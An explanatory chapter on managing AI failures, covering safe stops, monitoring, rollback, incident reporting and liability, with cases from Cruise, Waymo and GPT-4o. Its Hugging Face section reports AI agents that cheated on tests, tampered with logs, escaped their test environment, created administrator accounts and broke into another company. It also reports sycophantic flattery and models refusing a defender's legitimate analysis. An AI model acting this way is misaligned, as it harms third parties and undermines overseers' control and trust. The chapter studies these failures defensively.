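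None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026, which may abstain more reliably. Until someone measures that, a firm shouldn't rely on a model's expressions of doubt as its only trigger. A fixed rule can send some cases to a person before the model sees them, such as invoices without a supplier number.

### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

Abstention works only if a case can wait for someone to review it. A driverless car takes up space on the road while it waits, so its designers have to decide where and how it should stop.

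On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but still hit her. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. It made the car try to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was, and the car pulled the woman forward. Cruise later said the distance was approximately 20 feet, or six metres. The woman was injured but survived.

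Pulling over is reasonable after many collisions because it clears the lane and protects passengers from the traffic behind, but it was the wrong choice for a Cruise robotaxi with a pedestrian under it. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* describes the findings of Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

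The car could have stayed still, which would have been a safe state. To choose correctly between two ways of stopping, the software had to detect what had happened, and it failed to do so. Leveson points out that a system may have several safe states, depending on conditions. Each additional one gives the designer more flexibility but also creates another opportunity for the system to choose wrongly.

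Cruise paused its driverless operations on 26 October and filed a recall of the faulty software on 7 November. NHTSA records that the recalled software affected 950 vehicles.

### Waymo: hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

Staying still can also cause harm, as it did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a large fleet of driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the reply.

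Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a company blog post, explains that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in their requests for confirmation. Replies came late, and cars waiting for them added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

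Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission and the city's response give more detail. The response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also represents the views of San Francisco's police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
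| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic or other people's driving.

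The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars. The authority also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. The agency concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also believes its records leave out many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

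Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because the cars already on the road still had to get out of the way. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, someone may have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

### How a backlog forms

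A simple calculation shows how a precaution that normally works can fail across a whole fleet. The figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had for each car. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, each request takes half a minute, and ten people answer them. The ten can handle 1,200 requests an hour and receive 800, so cars rarely wait long.

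Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask for help after each 15 minutes of driving. The fleet could send up to 3,200 requests an hour, but the staff can still answer only 1,200, so each of the 800 cars gets one answer every 40 minutes. It drives for 15 of those minutes and waits for the other 25, which means about 500 cars are standing still at any moment.

Doubling the staff to 20 would cut the wait to about five minutes, but about 200 cars would still be waiting. If the company instead gave the cars enough information to need help only once an hour again, the original ten people could handle the requests.

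Chow's rule can go wrong in the same way, because it treats the cost of a referral as fixed. A referral that costs $50 when one model refers a case may cost much more when hundreds do so at once, since each new request makes the others wait. The best threshold for one car can then be wrong for the fleet. The delays may also harm people who aren't customers, such as the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance.

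Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both measures are reactive, because someone or something has to discover the power cut first. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and exercises to test them. Such a plan could also cover an earthquake that cuts off the cars' communications, since remote workers couldn't respond then, however many the company employed.

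### Designing the stop

Stopping an AI system has consequences, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other action. If a firm halts a bookkeeping agent halfway through a payroll, only some employees will have been paid, and restarting from the beginning could pay them twice. Leveson distinguishes three kinds of stop: a normal emergency stop, which cuts the power; a production stop, which lets the current task finish; and a protection stop, which shuts the system down immediately but not necessarily by cutting the power, since that could cause damage. Finishing the payroll is best if the problem is unrelated to the payments, but an immediate halt is best if the money is going to the wrong accounts, so someone has to know which is the case before choosing how to stop the agent.

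Designers can reduce this dependence by keeping each step small and complete. If the agent prepares the whole payroll and the bank accepts all of it or none of it, a sudden halt can't leave the payroll half paid. The firm can also decide in advance what the agent does when a request for approval gets no answer. An agent that waits indefinitely with the ledger locked stops everyone else from using it, so after ten minutes the agent might discard its draft and release the lock.

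Many firms may also have the same fallback plan. If thousands of customers use one model and its provider goes down, they all switch to manual work or to a second provider at the same time. Temporary staff may then be impossible to find, and the second provider may slow down or fail under the extra load. A firm that tests its fallback on a quiet day learns only that it works when other firms don't need it. To prepare for a shared failure, the firm has to reserve staff or computing capacity in advance, or decide which tasks can wait.

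## Detecting, containing and undoing failures

A fallback keeps some work going during a failure, but somebody still has to find the fault, stop it and correct what it changed. Reactive strategies do this in steps, and each step depends on preparations that a firm must make before the failure begins.

### What each step needs

| Step | What happens | What the firm must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The firm records what the system does and looks for signs of failure | Logs that the system cannot alter |
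| Alarm | A warning reaches someone who can act on it | A threshold for warnings, and staff on duty at all hours |
| Diagnosis | Staff work out what failed and what it affected | Records of the model version, instructions and inputs |
| Containment | Staff stop the harm from spreading | Authority to stop the system, and a means that works whatever the system does |
| Rollback or recall | The firm returns to an earlier version and corrects or retrieves faulty output | A working earlier version, tested backups, and a record of where outputs went |
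| Repair | The firm removes the cause | Tests that reproduce the failure, and a condition for restarting |
| Learning | The firm changes its practice and warns others | A review process, and someone responsible for acting on its results |

Logs need protection because an agent that can edit them can remove the evidence of a failure. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion found that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating on a test. Logs are safer on a separate system where the agent can add entries but not delete them.

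A language model's failures are harder to diagnose than an ordinary program's, because the model may not repeat its mistake when someone asks the same question again. Staff therefore need the exact model version, the instructions it received, the documents it read and the results its tools returned.

To contain a failure, the firm has to decide in advance who may stop the system, because a night-shift employee who must first reach a director may lose hours. The method also matters, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it, whereas cancelling the agent's passwords and access tokens works even if the agent ignores instructions.

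Rolling back a model leaves the effects of its earlier actions in place. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant posts 1,000 entries a day, and a faulty update makes 2% of them wrong for ten days. Returning to the earlier version prevents further errors from the update but leaves 200 wrong entries in the ledger. Restoring the ledger from a backup made before the update removes those 200, along with 9,800 correct entries. Reversing only the wrong entries is usually better, but it requires a log of the assistant's entries and a way to check them.

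Firms also need to test their backups. A firm that regularly restores one to a spare machine knows that it works and how long restoring it takes.

### Setting the alarm

The rarer failures are, the larger the share of false alarms, even from an accurate monitor. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a failure, and a monitor flags 99% of failures and 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions, the results are:

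| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless action | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about one in 100. The monitor catches nearly every failure, but harmless actions are so common that 1% of them outnumber the failures by about 100 to one.

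Suppose the firm raises the alarm threshold, so that the monitor flags only 80% of failures but just 0.05% of harmless actions. It then produces about 580 alarms, of which 80 are real, and misses 20 failures instead of one. If checking an alarm costs $20, the higher threshold saves about $190,000 in checks but lets through 19 more failures. It is therefore cheaper only if a missed failure costs less than about $10,000. When failures are serious enough, a monitor can be worth having even if 99% of its alarms are false.

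This comparison assumes that staff check the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. If they get used to false alarms and dismiss half of the real ones, they catch about 50 failures with the sensitive monitor, fewer than the 80 they catch with the less sensitive one.

Long tasks make false alarms more likely. An agent that takes 100 harmless actions, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, sets off at least one alarm 63% of the time. Calling a person only after three alarms cuts the chance of a needless call to about 8%. However, this rule misses failures that consist of a single action, such as the command that deleted PocketOS's data.

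The response to an alarm can depend on how strong the evidence is. Pausing an agent for a minute causes little disruption, so a program can do it at the slightest suspicion. A second check that uses different evidence can then determine whether to alert a person.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

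OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before the launch:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on prepared questions | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it | The measures did not reveal sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off | OpenAI gave the other results more weight |

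The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so they did not check whether the model was too agreeable to ordinary ones.

The A/B test was a poor second check for another reason. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests judge models by the same kind of ratings. People often approve of flattery, so the training and the test had a common-cause failure, in which the bias that probably helped cause the problem also made the test result look better.

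Real use revealed the problem, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so the prompt change partly protected users in the meantime.

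OpenAI could roll the model back within days because ordinary users could see the failure, and because the company ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version. The rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and said that behavioural problems could now block a launch. It also committed to acting on testers' doubts even when the measurements look good. This lowers the threshold for an alarm, so OpenAI will probably delay some harmless updates, but delaying an update does much less damage than releasing one like this.

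### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were looking for answers to the test, and many of the tasks may have had no known solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

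| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
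| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

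OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, responders traced the activity to the right test, but nobody stopped it. The late-May observations did not help either, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. The failure came after detection, in judging the warnings and passing them on, so better detection alone would not have solved this.

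The repair in early July was also too narrow. OpenAI closed the route it had found and removed the shared password, then restarted the tests within two days. Agents found another way out a day later. If OpenAI had first checked whether agents could still reach the internet by any route, the tests might have stayed paused for longer.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI system that sorts security warnings detected an intrusion by connecting several signals. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords and access tokens. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

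The analysis nearly stalled because the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first would not process the attack records. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and advises other firms to have such a model ready before an incident.

OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know at first that they were investigating the same attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The companies could make this match because both had kept good records.

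Containment at OpenAI took more than a day. Responders stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut the test environment's outside connections. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but it found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. Even a developer with full control of its models may need a better record of where they are running. Stopping the original agents was also not enough, because on 19 July agents using a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

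OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Its monitors had not covered the July tests. On 27 June, work continued because nobody thought it had to stop. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

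The rule will interrupt some harmless research, and it still depends on people. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. That would have been fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that lasted days, but not a deletion that takes nine seconds. OpenAI is also developing automatic shutdowns for when nobody answers.

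OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than detecting a live incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it.

Most of the evidence about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the late-May observations, the alert of 27 June and the response from 19 July onwards.

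### What nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can remove the file from its website and publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the original can keep using and sharing it. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out, when discussing the GPT-4o case, that OpenAI could not have rolled back an open-source model.

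The same property helped Hugging Face, because no provider could block its use of GLM-5.2 during the investigation. Publishing weights gives up one means of containing a failure but can make defenders less dependent on a supplier. A developer can delay publishing the weights and offer the model only on its own servers until it has seen how the model fails in real use. The delay helps only with failures that appear during that period.

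How much a firm can do after a leak depends on the data. It can make a stolen password useless by cancelling it, but it can't do the same for a medical record or for source code, such as the four private code repositories that agents downloaded from Hugging Face. Deleting the copies it knows about may limit further spread but doesn't show that no others exist.

Recalling a system also cannot undo decisions that people have already acted on. A lender can correct a faulty model and reconsider an application it wrongly refused, but the applicant may already have lost the house. Recall can still help where the effects continue, provided the firm knows whom the system affected. The firm can find those people if it has recorded which model version made each decision, but not from the model's average accuracy alone.

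### Duties to report incidents

Laws increasingly require developers to tell the authorities about serious failures. The deadlines differ:

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
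| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier models | January 2027 | 72 hours |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more specific deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

California's 15-day notification deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law at CounselStack, so the law speeds up notification but not detection. It may also be unclear when a company has discovered something if one team has seen it but the company's leaders have not, as happened at OpenAI in May.

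SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists tampering with a model that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The last category seems to fit the Hugging Face intrusion. But Goodwin (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and an analysis for the California Assembly gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

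California said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to replace his broader earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the intrusion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

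Like a less sensitive monitor, a high reporting threshold spares developers and officials many minor reports, but the authorities then hear little about the smaller failures that come before a large one. The contents of the reports also limit their value. Goodwin's list of those contents includes the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not the cause or the repair, which other developers would need to know to avoid the same failure.

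The state has other ways to get information. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion and other incidents, and Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November 2026, the attorney general sued the company, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Two days later, California published recommendations for further legislation, including ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

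### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Airlines look for safety problems before accidents happen. They monitor flight data, report near misses as well as accidents, and undergo internal and external audits. Each source can reveal problems that the others miss. AI developers could similarly publish how many dangerous requests their systems refuse, report failures that did no harm, and let auditors examine both their models and how they decide whether to release them.

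Near misses reveal a weakness before it does serious damage. OpenAI had several in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If developers shared reports of near misses, rivals could test their own systems for the same behaviour. Routine reporting also makes it harder for a company to treat a failure as something to hide.

Investigators then look for every point where someone or something could have stopped the failure, instead of fixing only the last one. In the Hugging Face intrusion, these include the impossible tasks, training that had rewarded similar cheating, the missing monitors and the decision not to stop on 27 June. Fixing several may also prevent a different failure that shares only one of these causes. Drills test the response itself, for example whether the staff on duty can shut down a model and find every running copy.

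The comparison has limits. A nuclear plant can screen and train its operators, but the developer of a public chatbot must expect careless and malicious users. Aviation has settled ideas of what counts as an incident, while AI developers have no agreed definition of a near miss. Public records can also be incomplete at first. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, dates from 20 July, a day before OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved.

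Developers have been slow to adopt even basic monitoring and incident response after deployment. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 with established security frameworks, and found that both practices were among the gaps.

Past accidents also show only part of the risk when a technology changes quickly. Aircraft of one type fly for decades, so a fault in one helps predict faults in the rest, but developers replace AI models within months and give them new abilities. Theory can suggest some failures before they occur, and fixing a broad weakness may help prevent failures nobody has seen, but neither covers every failure. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after April 2025 were a sensible response to the GPT-4o failure, but they were not designed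 to detect agents leaving messages for one another a year later.

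## Transferring risk by contract and by liability law

Firms often agree by contract who will bear the cost when a failure does harm that can't be undone, and the law limits what they can agree to.

### Transferring, sharing and imposing a loss

A firm transfers a loss only if another party agrees to bear it, usually for a price. For example, a supplier may promise to pay its customers' legal costs. Two parties can also share a loss, as when a supplier pays the first $100,000 and the customer pays the rest.

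A firm imposes a loss, rather than transferring it, when the loss falls on someone who never agreed to bear it and was offered nothing in return. The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise taxi in San Francisco had no contract with Cruise, and the patient in an ambulance delayed by a stopped Waymo car may never have used Waymo. Imposing a loss can look like transferring it from the firm's side, because the firm avoids the loss either way.

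Two large companies may negotiate a contract for months, while a job applicant may not even know that an employer uses screening software. Many cases fall in between, such as when a person opens a chatbot and accepts its terms with a click, probably without reading them.

### Contracts along the supply chain

An AI product often passes through several firms. A developer trains a model, an application builder turns it into a product, and a deployer uses the product in its business. The person affected may be a customer of the deployer or a stranger. Firms in the chain use four main tools to move losses among themselves:

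| Tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | One party promises to cover another's losses from certain claims | A developer pays if an author sues its customer over the model's output |
| Liability cap | Limits how much one party can owe another | A builder owes a customer no more than the past year's fees |
| Warranty | Promises that a product has certain qualities, while a disclaimer refuses to promise them | A builder promises that its product will run, but not that its answers will be correct |
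| Outsourcing | Another firm does the work and agrees to pay for some of its own mistakes | An employer hires a software company to rank applicants |

Anthropic began offering paying business customers an indemnity in January 2024. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* explains that Anthropic agreed to defend them against claims that their authorised use of the service, or its output, infringed a patent, trade secret, trademark or copyright. The promise did not cover customers who broke the usage rules, altered the output or combined the service with technology from elsewhere.

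These exclusions give customers a reason to stay careful. But the last one could matter a great deal to application builders, who combine models with other software. The indemnity also covered only intellectual property, so it would not have helped a customer whose agent deleted a database.

Customers can also indemnify AI providers. *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, records a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms requiring customers to indemnify the company. In another entry, ConductAtlas suggests that such promises may be hard to enforce against users under EU rules on unfair contract terms or California's doctrine of unconscionability, which lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair clauses.

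Other clauses narrow what the developer is responsible for. Under Anthropic's terms for schools, features that other companies supply through its service are not part of that service, and Anthropic "is not responsible for them". If a school connects Claude to another company's grading tool and the tool fails, the school has to seek a remedy from that company.

### Who pays for a $2 million mistake

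Suppose an accounting firm uses a bookkeeping agent that sends $2 million of a client's money to the wrong accounts, and nobody can get it back. The firm pays the application builder $20,000 a year, and the builder pays the model's developer $200,000 a year. Everyone agrees that a flaw in the model caused the mistake. The contracts decide who ends up with the loss:

| Contract terms | Client | Accounting firm | Builder | Developer |
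|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder and developer each cap liability at a year's fees | $0 | $1,980,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| The same, and the accounting firm caps its liability to the client at $100,000 | $1,900,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Builder gives the accounting firm an uncapped indemnity, and the developer keeps its cap | $0 | $0 | $1,800,000 | $200,000 |

The company that made the flawed model could fix the flaw for everyone at once. But in the first two rows it pays 1% of the loss, so it has little financial reason to do this apart from the risk of losing customers. The accounting firm can't repair the model, but it can limit how much the agent may pay out. A sensible contract therefore makes each party bear the losses it is best placed to prevent.

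An indemnity also covers a loss only up to the amount that the party giving it can pay. If the builder in the last row has only $500,000 of its own, it can pay $700,000 after collecting from the developer, and the accounting firm loses the remaining $1.3 million. A deployer should therefore check its suppliers' finances as well as the indemnities they offer. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* suggests that firms also require their AI vendors and customers to carry insurance.

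### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, that it has given uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). These indemnities have no fixed maximum, so what Anthropic owes depends on how much the other party loses.

Anthropic has also said that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Its agents can work in a customer's systems for days, and could delete data or make payments that are difficult to reverse. A cap set at a year's fees was easier to defend when AI systems only gave answers, because a wrong answer had no effect until a person acted on it.

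*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) lists the kinds of claim that Anthropic expects, including product liability, negligence and failure to warn. Many of these could come from people who never signed a contract with the company, and a contractual cap on liability generally binds only those who agreed to it.

A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely its listed risks are, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them. Long lists are common, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The uncapped indemnities, however, are promises the company has already made.

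Selling shares is a way of sharing risk. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from public and private investors in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If the company has to pay large damages, its new shareholders bear part of the loss, but none can lose more than they invested. Victims are not compensated for any harm beyond what the company can pay.

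### Air Canada and its chatbot

A deployer cannot always shift responsibility onto its software or the software's supplier. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the airline did not allow claims after travel and refused to refund the difference.

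British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Another page on the site gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

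The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada referred to its contract terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

### Workday and its customers' hiring decisions

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns the supplier's responsibility. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

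Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to sue it as the employers' agent, because he had alleged that they delegated to its software part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday reported that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period the claim covers.

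Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if the agency argument succeeds, a supplier cannot leave all the liability for a hiring tool with its customers. Customers also remain responsible for their own hiring, so an applicant could sue both the supplier and the employer.

### Open questions in the United States

American law has not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. The distinction matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, while a person suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. In May 2025, in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

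Free Press Journal adds that it is unclear when an agent's action legally binds the person who deployed it. If an agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of ten, either the buyer or the seller has to pay for the mistake. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unforeseen.

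### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

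The directive also restricts how companies transfer risk along the supply chain. The maker of a defective component, such as a model inside another company's product, can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to that person. The two companies can still agree between themselves who finally pays, and the directive allows a small software supplier to agree in advance that the larger manufacturer will not seek to recover the money from it.

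These rules cover only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. They don't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt, who overpaid for a ticket, or Mobley, who lost job opportunities, even if both had lived in Europe. It would not have covered PocketOS's booking records either, because those were business data.

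A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of a model's abilities may come to light only after deployment, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Late discovery alone would not excuse a developer, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the developer knew. The defence also covers the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers can't rely only on the state of knowledge at launch.

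The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already sold by then stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. If a state misses that deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

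A second proposal would have helped with some of the claims that the directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for cases where victims must prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. People with claims over discrimination or financial loss still depend on the rules of 27 countries, and the company often holds the evidence they need.

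### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. A party is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. It could halve that chance by spending $20 million on safety.

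| | Without the spending | With the spending | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected liability of the firm | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The spending is worth $50 million to society but only $5 million to the firm, because the firm can't lose more than its $1 billion. A firm that considers only its own money will not spend the $20 million. It would spend it only if it had at least $4 billion to lose, since half a percent of $4 billion is $20 million.

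In general, if $p$ is the chance of an accident, $D$ the damages and $A$ the firm's assets, the firm expects to pay

$$p \times \min(D, A)$$

The firm therefore has no financial reason to pay for reducing a disaster that would still bankrupt it. For example, an emergency shutdown that cut the harm from $10 billion to $2 billion would save society $80 million on average, but the firm would lose everything in both cases.

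A large company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting a risky activity into a small subsidiary or hiring a contractor with few assets to carry it out. Victims can usually recover damages from the parent company only in exceptional circumstances.

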